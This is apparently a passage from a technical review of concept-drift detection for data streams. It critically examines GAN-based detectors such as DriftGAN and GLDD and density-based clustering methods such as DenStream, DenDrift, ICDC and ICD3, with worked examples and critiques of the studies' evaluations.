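DriftGAN is designed for recurring drift. Three of its four developers had already combined a GAN with a separate feed-forward network to detect drift without labels. In DriftGAN, Fellicious and colleagues gave the discriminator a memory of past distributions. It works as follows:

1. The system takes the first 100 inputs as the current distribution and standardises each feature by its mean and standard deviation.
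2. The generator receives a sequence of recent real inputs and predicts the next one. It uses no random noise. Its loss is the squared error of the prediction plus a term that rewards it for fooling the discriminator.
3. The discriminator starts with two outputs, one for the current distribution and one for unseen distributions. The generator's predictions serve as the training examples for the unseen class.
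4. New inputs arrive in batches, and the discriminator assigns each input to one of its outputs. DriftGAN signals drift only if every input in the batch goes to the same output and that output is not the current distribution.
5. If the batch matches an earlier distribution, the system adds stored data from that period to the training data for the deployed classifier. If the batch matches nothing seen before, the discriminator gains a new output and the GAN trains again.

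A system that recognises an old distribution can reuse that distribution's labelled data straight away, such as last year's data when holiday shopping patterns return. With a detector that only signals a change, the operator would have to collect and label a new training set.

The class for unseen distributions is the weak point. Fellicious and colleagues treat the generator's predictions as examples of drifted data and argue that the generator can produce sequences unlike any earlier distribution. However, its squared-error loss pulls each prediction towards the actual next input, which usually comes from the current distribution. If successive inputs are unrelated, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. Many examples of "unseen" data could therefore lie near the middle of the current data, where inputs from a new distribution are unlikely to fall. The loss also rewards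 fooling the discriminator, which partly counteracts this but still favours predictions that resemble real data.

The rule that a whole batch must agree makes false alarms rare at the cost of missed changes. Suppose that drift is complete and the discriminator assigns each new input to the correct output with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance that a batch of 10 agrees is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

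About two batches in three would raise no alarm, and the average wait for an alarm would be nearly three batches. With batches of 50, the chance that a batch raises an alarm falls to about 0.5%, and the average wait rises to nearly 200 batches, or almost 10,000 inputs.

Gradual drift is much harder to detect under this rule. When half of the inputs come from the new distribution, even a discriminator that never makes a mistake would reach full agreement on only about one in 1,000 batches of 10. The rule also fails if the discriminator divides the new inputs between two outputs, for example because some resemble last winter's data and others resemble no earlier data. In real streams, neighbouring inputs tend to be alike, so the discriminator's mistakes are probably not independent. That would make agreement more likely both when drift is real and when nothing has changed.

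Fellicious and colleagues say they counter mode collapse by training on random mini-batches. This alone is unlikely to be enough, since standard GAN training already uses random mini-batches and mode collapse still occurs. The squared-error term probably gives more protection, because a generator that produces only one kind of output will predict many of the next inputs badly.

### DriftGAN's results

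Fellicious and colleagues tested DriftGAN on eight real datasets with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream one item at a time. After each alarm, they retrained the tree from scratch. They measured the tree's accuracy, which, as with D3, is only indirect evidence of how well the method detects drift. The table compares DriftGAN with OCDD, the outlier-based detector, and with three versions of the tree that used no detector. All figures are percentages.

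| Dataset | Trained once | Retrained on a schedule | Updated continuously | OCDD | DriftGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 56.44 | 75.40 | 77.69 | 86.22 | 79.86 |
| Poker | 50.12 | 63.05 | 74.08 | 76.63 | 76.99 |
| Cover Type | 47.69 | 55.48 | 82.49 | 88.36 | 82.49 |
| Rialto | 9.95 | 51.02 | 31.37 | 66.68 | 54.84 |
| Spam | 66.48 | 75.81 | 88.35 | 87.02 | 89.28 |
| Phishing | 83.49 | 89.18 | 90.26 | 90.56 | 91.37 |
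| Airlines | 56.13 | 59.72 | 63.88 | 63.16 | 65.59 |
| Outdoor | 15.21 | 12.00 | 57.15 | 62.24 | 62.57 |

DriftGAN was more accurate than OCDD on five datasets and less accurate on Electricity, Cover Type and Rialto. It won by an average of 1.2 percentage points and lost by an average of 8.0, so OCDD has the higher mean accuracy over all eight datasets, 77.6% against 75.4%. The results don't show that DriftGAN is the better detector, because if the two methods were equally good, DriftGAN would win at least five of the eight comparisons 36% of the time.

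The comparison may also involve different amounts of data. Fellicious and colleagues used only the first 50,000 items of the larger streams, because of the number of new drifts and the time needed to retrain after each one. They compared against published results, so OCDD's figures probably cover the full streams. The paper's text lists Rialto among the shortened streams, but its table marks Outdoor instead.

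The Airlines result is the clearest reason for caution about this kind of evaluation. DriftGAN beat OCDD by 2.4 points, its largest margin, but it detected no drift in the 50,000 items, so detection cannot explain the gain. Because its tree was never reset, it should also have scored the same as the continuously updated tree. Their scores differ by 1.7 points, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. On Cover Type the two scores are identical, as they would be if DriftGAN had raised no alarm.

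Simple updating is generally a strong competitor. DriftGAN beat OCDD on five datasets, and the continuously updated tree also beat OCDD on two of them, Spam and Airlines. DriftGAN beat the updated tree on seven datasets, usually by 1 to 5 points. It led by 23 points on Rialto, but retraining on a fixed schedule gained nearly 20 points there without any detector. The updated tree also learns from the true label of each item right after predicting it, so the experiment does not represent the situation in which an operator most needs an alarm that works without labels.

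Fellicious and colleagues suggest that DriftGAN did poorly on Electricity because of outliers within the window of 100 inputs. They also used the method to choose which orbits a classifier should train on, using magnetic measurements from MESSENGER, a NASA spacecraft that orbited Mercury. They report that DriftGAN did much better than random selection, which is encouraging for choosing training data but doesn't test the accuracy of its alarms.

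The paper acknowledges that training takes longer as the number of known distributions grows, and that the stored data take up memory. It keeps both networks small for this reason. The growing training time and memory use are a serious limitation for a monitor that has to run for years, especially if false alarms also create new outputs.

### Gan Loss Drift Detection

In the Slovenian-language paper *Zaznavanje spremembe učnega koncepta na podatkovnih tokovih slik*, Kuhta and Bosnić (2024) present Gan Loss Drift Detection (GLDD), a method for detecting drift in image streams. GLDD trains a GAN continuously on the incoming images and monitors the discriminator's loss, which jumps when the images change abruptly.

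GLDD uses a Wasserstein GAN, a variant intended to make training more stable and mode collapse less likely. Its discriminator, usually called a critic, gives each item a score f(x) that can be any number. With a gradient penalty, the critic's loss is

L = mean f(generated) − mean f(real) + λ × mean (‖∇f‖ − 1)²

The first two terms reward the critic for giving real images higher scores than generated ones. The last term, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope of f close to 1, usually at points between real and generated images, so the critic cannot widen the gap just by scaling up all its scores. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

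The gap between the two means approximates the Wasserstein distance. As Haloui and colleagues explain, this distance is

W = max over f of [ mean f(real) − mean f(generated) ]

where f ranges over functions whose slope is never more than 1. It equals the average distance by which one would have to move the items of one distribution to turn it into the other. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it keeps growing as two separate distributions move apart. If every real patient is 40 and every generated patient is 41, the Wasserstein distance is 1. If every generated patient is 60, the distance is 20. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 in both cases.

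Continuous training largely removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Just after a change, the real images come from the new distribution, while the generator still makes images like the old ones. The critic then learns to separate new data from an imitation of the old data, which is close to what D3 does. As the generator adapts to the new images, the loss gradually shrinks again. However, the GAN must train for as long as the monitor runs. Kuhta and Bosnić updated theirs after every image, which made training less stable, though they got satisfactory results by adjusting other settings.

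GLDD-KSWIN and GLDD-SPC are two methods for detecting a jump in the loss. GLDD-KSWIN compares recent loss values with older ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. GLDD-SPC keeps a moving average that gives more weight to recent values, and signals drift when enough values in a short window lie more than three standard deviations from it. Both ignore the unstable start of training and pause after each alarm to avoid reporting the same change twice.

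Kuhta and Bosnić used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, in its original form and in nine versions altered with changes such as rotation, mirroring, stretching and inversion of black and white. In the main test, the stream switched abruptly between versions 50 times, with 3,000 images from each. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 350 images of a switch. They also ran a noisy test in which each image had a 10% chance of coming from another version. The table gives averages over ten runs. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes that the method detected.

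| Method | Data | Precision | Recall | Delay (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLDD-KSWIN | clean | 0.79 | 0.90 | 42 |
| GLDD-SPC | clean | 0.92 | 0.67 | 13 |
| GLDD-KSWIN | noisy | 0.84 | 0.87 | 38 |
| GLDD-SPC | noisy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 10 |

On clean data, GLDD-KSWIN found about 45 of the 50 changes and raised roughly 12 false alarms over about 150,000 images. Some of those false alarms may have been repeat reports of changes it had already detected. In a smaller test with nine changes, it detected all nine but reported the inversion of black and white three times, because the loss took a long time to settle. A loss that declines slowly over hundreds of images violates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's assumption that values are independent.

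GLDD-SPC reacted faster but missed a third of the changes on clean data, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct on noisy data. Kuhta and Bosnić point out that they tuned the settings only on clean data, so further tuning might help.

This is more direct evidence than DriftGAN's, because the dates of the changes are known and the study measures both missed changes and false alarms. But the changes were sudden and mostly large. Inverting the images turns a dark background white, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on average brightness would detect that without a GAN. Kuhta and Bosnić compared their two variants only with each other, so the study doesn't establish that using a GAN was worthwhile. They also tuned the settings on the same ten versions of the digits used in the main test. They leave gradual drift and more complex photographs to future work.

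### A GAN detector for mobile networks

The generator can also supply reference data for an ordinary statistical test. Gudepu, Chirumamilla and colleagues do this in *GAN-Based Drift and Anomaly Detection for Open Radio Access Networks* to monitor a model that forecasts mobile network traffic. The discriminator scores each forecast, and if a score falls outside the range observed in training, the system starts collecting data for retraining. The final decision is based on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares ten forecasts with ten values from the generator. The system signals drift if the p-value is below 0.0016.

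For two samples of ten, a p-value that low requires D, the largest gap between the cumulative shares, to be at least 0.9, so the forecasts and the generated values must barely overlap. The test can react quickly to a drastic change but will usually miss a moderate one.

Gudepu and colleagues tested the detector on data from Colosseum, a network testbed, in which the users stood still for 150 milliseconds and then began to move at 3 metres per second. The GAN detector signaled drift 10 milliseconds after the change. An outlier detector called Local Outlier Factor took 50 milliseconds, and a limit on the forecast error took 150.

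These delays come from a single change and depend heavily on the settings. The outlier detector had to find new data in four consecutive windows before signaling drift, while the GAN detector needed only one. The outlier detector had no false positives, compared with 1.6% for the GAN detector, and both had an overall accuracy of 98%.

Running the same test against stored traffic from the reference period would have been a simpler baseline, and it would have shown whether the generator added anything. If the generator reproduces only part of the normal traffic, the test may signal drift when the network has not changed.

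### Later uses of GANs and discriminators

A GAN can be trained to imitate drift. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, trained GANs on past changes in malware and added their predictions of future samples to a classifier's training data. Among the families that had changed the most, this raised the detection rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points on one dataset and 3.2 on another, with a gain of 13 points in the best week.

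In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) also use a GAN to make a classifier more resistant to drift. They study performative drift, in which a model's own predictions change the inputs it later receives. A lender's model might cause this if applicants learn which answers lead to approval.

*What Changed?* (2026) detects drift using discriminators without a generator. It argues that classifiers like D3's can detect only input shift, and the same is true of a GAN trained on inputs alone. The paper proposes using a pair of discriminators to compute one statistic for changes in P(X) and another for changes in P(Y|X). In theory, the second is exactly zero when only the inputs have shifted, so an alarm can indicate which kind of drift occurred. But measuring changes in P(Y|X) requires labels, so this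 method cannot replace an input monitor until labels arrive.

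## Using density-based clusters to find new, moving and vanishing groups of inputs

A discriminator scores each input separately, so ten unfamiliar images may all get low scores whether they come from ten unrelated camera faults or from one new kind of scene. Density-based clustering can distinguish these cases because only images of the same scene form a cluster. It also records the ordinary groups, so it can be used to detect when one moves or stops receiving inputs.

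### How DBSCAN finds clusters

Many of these methods build on DBSCAN, an algorithm that Ester, Kriegel, Sander and Xu proposed in 1996. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum count, and sorts points into three types:

- A core point has at least the minimum count of points within the radius, including itself.
- A border point has fewer, but lies within the radius of a core point.
- A noise point is neither a core point nor a border point.

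DBSCAN starts a cluster at a core point, adds every point within the radius, and repeats this from each new core point it reaches. Border points join the cluster but do not extend it. Because clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour, they can have any shape, and the user does not have to choose their number in advance.

With a radius of 0.15 and a minimum count of 3, the readings 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 form a cluster, and 5.0 is noise. The reading 1.1 is a core point because three readings lie within its radius (1.0, 1.2 and 1.1 itself), and 1.2 is a core point for the same reason. The readings 1.0 and 1.3 have only two each, but both are within the radius of a core point, so they are border points.

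If 5.1 arrives next, 5.0 and 5.1 each have only two points within the radius, so both are noise. When 5.2 arrives, 5.1 has three points within the radius and becomes a core point. This creates a second cluster, which a detector can treat as drift.

DBSCAN does not take time into account, which causes two problems on a long stream. If one reading in every thousand has always been a stray near 5, a cluster will form there after about 3,000 readings even though nothing has changed. The detector would also have to store every reading. Streaming versions solve both problems by keeping short summaries and gradually reducing the weight of old data.

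### Micro-clusters in DenStream

DenStream, which Cao, Ester, Qian and Zhou published in 2006, summarises nearby points in a micro-cluster, a record of their total weight, centre and radius. A point's weight fades with age, so at time t the weight of a micro-cluster is

w = Σ 2^(−λ(t − tᵢ))

where tᵢ is the arrival time of point i. If λ is 0.1 per minute, a point counts as 1 on arrival, ½ after 10 minutes and ¼ after 20. DenStream does not need to remember the separate arrival times, because it can fade the whole sum at once and add 1 for each new point.

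DenStream handles a new point as follows:

1. It tries to add the point to the nearest established micro-cluster, and does so if the radius stays within a limit ε.
2. If that fails, it tries the nearest outlier micro-cluster, a small group that has not yet proved itself.
3. If that fails too, the point starts an outlier micro-cluster of its own.
4. When the weight of an outlier micro-cluster passes a threshold, DenStream promotes it to an established one.
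5. At regular intervals, DenStream removes established micro-clusters whose weight has fallen below the threshold, and outlier ones that have grown too slowly for their age.

When someone asks for the final clusters, DenStream runs a version of DBSCAN on the established micro-clusters. *Whareformer* (2026), a system that tracks objects through long first-person videos, adapts DenStream to record what each object looks like. For example, a new view of a cup goes into a temporary micro-cluster, which becomes permanent only if the view recurs.

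The fading rate determines how common a group must be to count as a cluster. In a steady stream, the weights of all the points add up to a constant, as *Clustering Stream Data by Exploring the Evolution of Density Mountain* (2017) notes. With one point per minute, that constant is

1 / (1 − 2^(−λ))

For λ = 0.1, the total weight is about 15. If the promotion threshold is 2.4, a group needs about 16% of the stream to stay above it. For λ = 0.01, the total weight is about 145, and 1.7% of the stream is enough. A reading that turns up once in a thousand will hardly ever form a cluster at either setting.

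Slower fading therefore lets DenStream keep rarer groups, but it also delays detecting that a group has vanished. If a cluster that was receiving the whole stream suddenly receives nothing, its weight falls below 2.4 after 26 minutes with λ = 0.1, but only after almost 10 hours with λ = 0.01.

### Slow movement without an alarm

Fading also lets a cluster follow its data. Suppose a group of readings slides upwards by 0.01 a minute. With λ = 0.1, the weighted average age of the points is about 14 minutes, so the centre trails the newest readings by 0.14. If ε is 0.5, each new reading still fits into the old micro-cluster. After a day the group has moved by 14.4, nearly 30 times ε, and no new cluster has appeared. If the group slides faster, its readings may no longer fit into one micro-cluster, but DBSCAN can link the new micro-clusters to the old ones and still report a single cluster.

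This behaviour is ideal for keeping clusters up to date, but it is a serious flaw in a drift alarm, because the deployed model still uses the rule it learned from the original readings. The simplest remedy is to save the clusters from the training period and measure how far each one has moved since then. This works for the same reason that a fixed reference window catches slow drift better than a sliding one.

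Another option is to make the centre move less. *A Novel Incremental Clustering Technique with Concept Drift Detection* (Woodbright, Rahman and Islam, 2020) defines the centre as the average of all the records a cluster has ever received. In a cluster of 10,000 records, a new record moves the centre by one ten-thousandth of the distance between them. A sliding group eventually leaves the cluster's radius, and its records then count as outliers. The paper's method, UIClust, uses k-means, which divides data around a chosen number of centres, but the same rule would work with micro-clusters.

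### Changes that can raise an alarm

A new cluster is only one of the possible signs of drift. The table gives examples from a traffic camera.

| Change | Example | Possible alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Electric scooters come into use | A new cluster forms |
| Death | The city bans lorries | A cluster's weight falls below a minimum |
| Split | Half of the buses get a new colour | One cluster separates into two |
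| Merger | Fog makes cars and vans look alike | Two clusters join |
| Movement | Dust builds up on the lens | A centre is too far from its saved position |
| Density or share | The number of taxis doubles | A cluster receives a larger share of inputs |
| Noise | The camera develops random faults | More inputs stay outside every cluster |

Not all algorithms detect all of these changes. Isaksson, Dunham and Hahsler compared stream clustering algorithms and report that DenStream can create, remove and fade clusters, but can merge them only in its final offline step and cannot split them. A detector built on DenStream would have to compare successive sets of final clusters to find a split.

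UIClust raises an alarm if a batch contains too many outliers, or if a cluster's number of records has changed too much since the previous batch. The published pseudocode checks only for increases, so it can miss a cluster's disappearance unless the missing records appear as outliers or make another cluster grow sharply.

UIClust also guards against temporary faults. After an alarm, it builds a second set of clusters from the new data alongside the old ones. It switches to the new set only if the old clusters fail to settle over three consecutive batches. A sensor that fails for one batch therefore does not cause retraining, but UIClust responds to a lasting change up to three batches later.

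### Alarms based on a comparison of densities

DCDD, DenDrift, ICDC and a 2019 scheme for social media posts all combine drift detection with density-based clustering. Only ICDC uses the clusters themselves to signal drift. DCDD and the 2019 scheme compare two summaries of density.

*Effective Density-Based Concept Drift Detection for Evolving Data Streams* (Cui, Tian and Shen, 2024) introduces DCDD to avoid fixing the window size in advance. DCDD divides the input space into cells by cutting the range of every feature into equal intervals, then counts the items in each cell. A cell is dense if its count is at least a set multiple of the average for non-empty cells. For example, if the multiple is 0.5 and the average is 10, a cell needs at least 5 items to be dense.

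DCDD then compares the dense cells of the current window with those of all the data since the last drift. If the difference is below a threshold, it adds the new counts to the old ones. If the difference is larger, it signals drift, starts again from the new counts and forms clusters from the old ones. These clusters therefore describe the data from before the drift and are not used to detect it.

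While the data are stable, the window grows by the number of items in newly dense cells, and after drift it returns to its initial size. Once DCDD has recorded enough periods, a prediction model estimates how many items the next period will contain and sets the window to half that number. In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues trained the prediction model after 10,000 drifts. A system that drifted once a day would take 27 years to drift that many times, so few deployed monitors would ever use the prediction.

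They compared DCDD with DCDA, an earlier method that compares adjacent windows of fixed size. On artificial data with 15% noise, DCDD had much better precision and slightly worse recall. On KDD Cup 99, a collection of simulated network connections for intrusion detection, DCDD ran about eight times as fast. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was slightly better over the first 10,000 drifts and clearly better after that. But the paper does not explain how they determined when the true drifts in KDD Cup 99 occurred, and DCDA was the only method they compared with DCDD.

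DCDD's weighting of old data is also puzzling. The printed weight of an old cell is 1/δ^(age − 1), with δ between 0 and 1, so it grows with age. If δ is 0.5, a cell last updated four time steps ago counts eight times as much as one updated one step ago. Unless this is a misprint, a group that has merely been absent for a while could set off the alarm.

Suprem (2019), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Weak Supervision on Streaming Unlabeled Data*, reduces the comparison to a single number per item, its distance from the average of its window. The method finds a band of distances that contains a set share of the items, such as 70%. It then compares the old and new distributions of distance within the band using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

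KL = Σ P_old(x) log( P_old(x) / P_new(x) )

The divergence is 0 when the distributions match. If the old items split evenly between the inner and outer halves of the band and the new items split 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The method signals drift when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method uses a single centre, so it cannot represent separate groups, although the paper calls it density-based clustering. It can also miss a new group that is as far from the centre as the old ones. If points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), they all stay at distance 1 from the centre, so the divergence is zero. ODIN later gave each cluster its own centre and density band.

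Suprem tested the scheme on social media posts about disasters from 2014 to 2018. Even after keyword filtering, about 94% of the posts were noise, which might include posts about a landslide election victory. The system labelled about 5% of the posts automatically by matching them to news articles and government reports, but this matching could only confirm that a post was relevant.

After an alarm, the system retrains each existing classifier on recent posts inside its band and trains a new classifier on posts that no band covers. The system also trains on the other 95% of posts, using labels it assigns itself, which is the weak supervision in the paper's title. Suprem intends these labels to count for less the farther a post is from a confirmed one.

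Suprem reports that the system, without human intervention, had precision above 90% in 2018, four years after the first deployment. This is encouraging for the system as a whole but weak evidence for the alarm. Precision does not measure how many relevant posts the system missed, and retraining on a fixed schedule might have worked as well.

### DenDrift and the Page-Hinkley test

In *DenDrift*, Sedaghatbaf, Ranta-aho and colleagues (2021) used drift detection to profile the computers, or hosts, in networks monitored by the security company F-Secure. They wanted to group hosts that run similar programs and identify unusual ones. They grouped the hosts with DenStream, but cite earlier experiments in which its clusters got worse under drift. DenDrift therefore adds a separate detector that resets DenStream when many hosts have changed.

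Each day, DenDrift makes a table M with a row for every host and a column for every program, and records how often each host ran each program. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this large table as the product of two much smaller ones:

M ≈ H × W

Each row of H describes one host with a few numbers (2 or 10 in the experiments on the F-Secure data). DenDrift applies a Page-Hinkley test to each number and counts a host as changed if any of its tests raises an alarm.

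The Page-Hinkley test detects a lasting change in an average by adding up small deviations. In its usual form, the test for a rise keeps the sum

Uₙ = Σ (xᵢ − mean − δ)

and raises an alarm when Uₙ exceeds its lowest past value by a threshold. A mirrored sum detects a fall. The allowance δ stops tiny deviations from building up. The formula printed in the DenDrift paper omits the mean, and without it the sum would keep rising for any feature whose normal value was above the allowance.

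For example, suppose a feature normally equals 10, δ is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If the feature rises to 12 and the reference mean stays at 10, the sum grows by 1.5 a day and passes the threshold on the fourth day. A one-day rise to 12 adds 1.5, which the next three normal days cancel, and a permanent rise to 10.4 never triggers an alarm because the increase is smaller than δ.

When enough hosts have changed, DenDrift enters a change mode but does not signal drift. It waits until the number of changing hosts drops, then uses a spare set of Page-Hinkley tests to compare the hosts with their state before the change. It signals drift and resets DenStream if the hosts are still different, or records a temporary disturbance if they have returned to normal. This prevents unnecessary retraining but delays the drift alarm until the period of change has ended.

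The F-Secure data covered about 2,000 hosts and a million programs over 92 days. DenDrift signaled drift on day 43, when more than 100 hosts had changed, and Sedaghatbaf and colleagues traced this to a pilot test that had started a few days earlier. On day 72, the version with ten features per host detected a sudden change in more than 150 hosts and classified it as temporary. The pilot test is good evidence that the first alarm was real. But this is the study's only confirmed drift, and nobody checked how many other changes the detector missed.

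Resetting DenStream after day 43 improved its clustering accuracy by about 10%. This figure is hard to interpret because the hosts had no true labels. The paper labelled each host by its highest-valued feature, so the accuracy measures agreement with the factorisation rather than with an independent grouping.

Sedaghatbaf and colleagues also made three artificial streams with a single drift in each, which was abrupt in the first, gradual in the second and incremental in the third. DenDrift detected all three drifts after a short delay and recovered its clustering accuracy, while DenStream on its own lost accuracy and in some cases did not recover. One drift per stream is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

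The daily factorisation could cause false alarms. The equation does not fix the order or scale of the features, so feature 1 on Monday could become feature 2 on Tuesday, and every host would seem to have changed. The paper does not describe a step for matching features between days. The experiments produced few alarms, so this probably did not happen often, but implementations of the method should include a matching step.

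### ICDC and alarms based on the clusters

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Incremental Density-Based Clustering Algorithm for Concept Drift Detection and Adaption*, use changes in the clusters to detect drift. Their algorithm, ICDC, keeps micro-clusters of a fixed radius. A new point joins the nearest micro-cluster if it lies within the radius and that micro-cluster has received data recently. Otherwise it goes into a buffer of outlier groups. A group becomes a micro-cluster when it has gathered enough points, and expires if it receives none for a set time. Points must therefore be close in both space and time to form a new micro-cluster, which keeps rare, scattered noise out of the clusters.

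ICDC then links micro-clusters that overlap in space and whose active periods overlap in time. A set of linked micro-clusters forms a macro-cluster, which can have any shape. If a micro-cluster in the middle expires, the macro-cluster can split.

ICDC signals drift when a new macro-cluster appears or when the centre of an existing one moves by more than 6σ. The paper justifies the second rule with the divergence between two normal distributions that have the same standard deviation σ:

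KL = (μ₂ − μ₁)² / (2σ²)

The divergence grows with the distance between the means, and a normal distribution has 99.7% of its values within 3σ of its mean. If σ is the spread of the data, 6σ is a very high limit, because ICDC would not react to a move of 3σ, even though two normal distributions that far apart overlap by only 13%. But the paper estimates σ from the updates to the centre, which should normally vary less than the data. It does not specify which earlier position of the centre is the reference, although this determines whether ICDC can detect gradual movement.

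Lu, Fan and colleagues compared ICDC with four other detectors on five artificial streams of 9,000 items. The table shows the results for ICDC, ADWIN and KSWIN, which runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on two windows. Delays are averages, measured in items.

| Stream | ICDC precision | ADWIN precision | KSWIN precision | ICDC delay | ADWIN delay | KSWIN delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jumps | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 11 | 14 |
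| Small shifts | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 37 | 91 | 15 |
| Jumps every 500 items | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 22.5 | 19.3 |
| Mixed changes | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 48.7 | 105 | 35.5 |
| SEA | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 144.5 | 379 | 68 |

ICDC detected every change, and it reacted fastest to large jumps because a few points are enough to form a new cluster. It did less well when the old and new data overlapped. On the stream of small shifts, almost two thirds of its alarms were false. KSWIN reacted sooner than ICDC on three of the five streams.

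On SEA, a standard test stream, 85% of ICDC's alarms were false, so it means little that ICDC missed no changes there. In the usual version of SEA, only the labelling rule changes, so a detector that sees only inputs could detect the drift only by chance. The version in this study may also change the inputs, because the study's ranges for the two classes leave a widening gap between them.

By the paper's own figures, ICDC's lead in precision is significant over only one of its four competitors, HDDM_W, although the paper reports a significant lead over all four. Its formula requires a difference of at least 2.72 in average rank. ICDC's average rank for precision is 1.2, compared with 2.6 for ADWIN, 3.0 for KSWIN and 4.4 for HDDM_W, the worst method.

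Tuning may also have favoured ICDC. Lu, Fan and colleagues chose its settings by searching for the best result on an early part of each stream, and they give the first 10,000 items as an example. Each of these artificial streams has only 9,000 items, so if they followed that example, they tuned the settings on all the data used in the test.

The ICDC paper acknowledges that the method cannot tell a new kind of data from a cluster of faulty readings. A broken sensor that repeats the same wrong value produces a very dense cluster. Waiting for several batches, as UIClust does, helps with a brief fault but not with a permanent one, so someone still has to look at a few items from the new cluster.

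### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, ordinary data break up into many small clusters that keep appearing and disappearing, which causes false alarms. If it is too large, a new group falls inside an old cluster and the drift is missed. In the example with readings near 1 and 5, a radius of 3.7 or more would join the readings 1.3 and 5.0 and hide the new group.

ICDC's results can be sensitive to these settings. On Covtype, a dataset of forest types, Lu, Fan and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true types with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. The best score was 0.139, with a radius of 0.2 and an expiry time of 250. Increasing the radius to 0.3 reduced the score to 0.054. Changing the expiry time reduced it to 0.035 at 240 and 0.041 at 260. On KDD Cup 99, all the settings they tried scored above 0.93.

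A common way to choose the radius is to measure the distance from each reference point to, say, its fourth-nearest neighbour and sort these distances. They often rise slowly and then sharply, and the bend suggests a suitable radius. An operator can also test the radius by running the detector on a stable period from the past and counting the new clusters, each of which is a false alarm.

### Clusters of unequal density

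Sometimes no single radius finds every group. Suppose the readings contain two dense groups, 1.0 to 1.3 and 1.6 to 1.9 in steps of 0.1, and a sparse group at 3.0, 3.35, 3.7 and 4.05. With a minimum count of 3, a radius of 0.15 finds the two dense groups but leaves the sparse one as noise. The sparse group needs a radius of at least 0.35, which merges the dense groups because they are only 0.3 apart.

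Ankerst, Breunig, Kriegel and Sander presented an early solution to this problem, the OPTICS algorithm, in 1999. It orders the points so that close neighbours are adjacent and records how large the radius must be to reach each one. In a plot of these radii, dense and sparse clusters appear as valleys of different depths. Standard OPTICS needs all the data at once, so it cannot be applied directly to a stream.

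*TNStream* (2025), which proposes its own method for clusters of unequal density, describes several streaming alternatives. One of them, MuDi-Stream, combines micro-clusters with a grid. Another, DBSTREAM, by Hahsler and Bolaños, tracks the density that neighbouring micro-clusters share and uses it to form the final clusters (*On the Runtime-Efficacy Trade-off of Anomaly Detection Techniques for Real-Time Streaming Data*, 2017). Two dense groups with a nearly empty gap between them can then stay separate even if their micro-clusters touch.

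### Distances in high dimensions

Distances between items vary less, relative to their average, as the number of features grows. Suppose each item has 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between two random items averages √2,000, or about 44.7, with a standard deviation of only about 1. DBSCAN would classify almost every item as noise with a radius of 40 and put them all into one cluster with a radius of 50.

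A real change can be hard to detect from such distances. If every feature of the new items shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the average distance between an old and a new item rises only from 44.7 to 45.7. Comparing the feature averages in two windows of a few hundred items would easily reveal the same change. Grids have a related problem, because cutting each of the 34 continuous features in KDD Cup 99 into only two intervals gives 17 billion cells, far more than there are items.

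Suprem tried three distance measures on the disaster posts. Euclidean (straight-line) distance kept signaling drift late in the stream, which triggered retraining. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between features, detected drift early and then less often. Suprem considers the late Euclidean alarms false and the retraining unnecessary. The classifiers did perform worse with these alarms, but the stream had no known drift dates to check them against.

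The advantage of cosine distance probably did not come from better contrast. For vectors x and y of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so the two measures rank neighbours in exactly the same order. Cosine distance differs only by ignoring the length of the vectors, which may help if length reflects something irrelevant. L1 distance also loses contrast when there are many independent features.

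A more general remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first, with an encoder or a factorisation like DenDrift's. Real features are usually correlated, so far fewer dimensions can preserve most of their structure. However, the reduction can also discard the drift. DenDrift detected the temporary change on day 72 with ten features per host, but not with two.

### Small groups hidden by large ones

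A detector that tests all the data together can miss a complete change in a small group. Suppose a small cluster makes up 1/16 of the data. Even if every item in it moves, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for the whole window cannot exceed 1/16, or about 0.06. To detect this at the 5% level, the detector would need about 950 items in each window. If it tested the small cluster separately, and the cluster's values had moved completely out of their old range, four old and four new items would be enough. Four new items from the cluster would arrive in about 64 items of the stream.

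In *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the masking effect and propose ICD3, a detector that monitors each cluster separately. Its clustering is only partly density-based. ICD3 uses density to choose starting points and to decide which groups to merge, but assigns every item to its nearest prototype, a representative point. Unlike DBSCAN, it has no radius or minimum count and leaves no items as noise.

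To choose where its prototypes start, ICD3 calculates each item's density from the distances to the items that have it as their nearest neighbour. It then picks the items farthest from any denser item, so the peak of a small cluster can be selected as easily as the peak of a large one. The prototypes compete for each item, and the winner moves towards it while the others move away. If every prototype wins some items, ICD3 adds another in case the clusters need a finer description. Afterwards, it merges neighbouring groups, starting with those that have the least visible drop in density between them.

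ICD3 then trains a one-class classifier for each cluster, whereas OCDD draws one boundary around all the data. ICD3 assigns the items in each new batch to the same clusters and signals drift if more than 20% of the items in any cluster fall outside that cluster's boundary. The operator also learns which cluster has changed.

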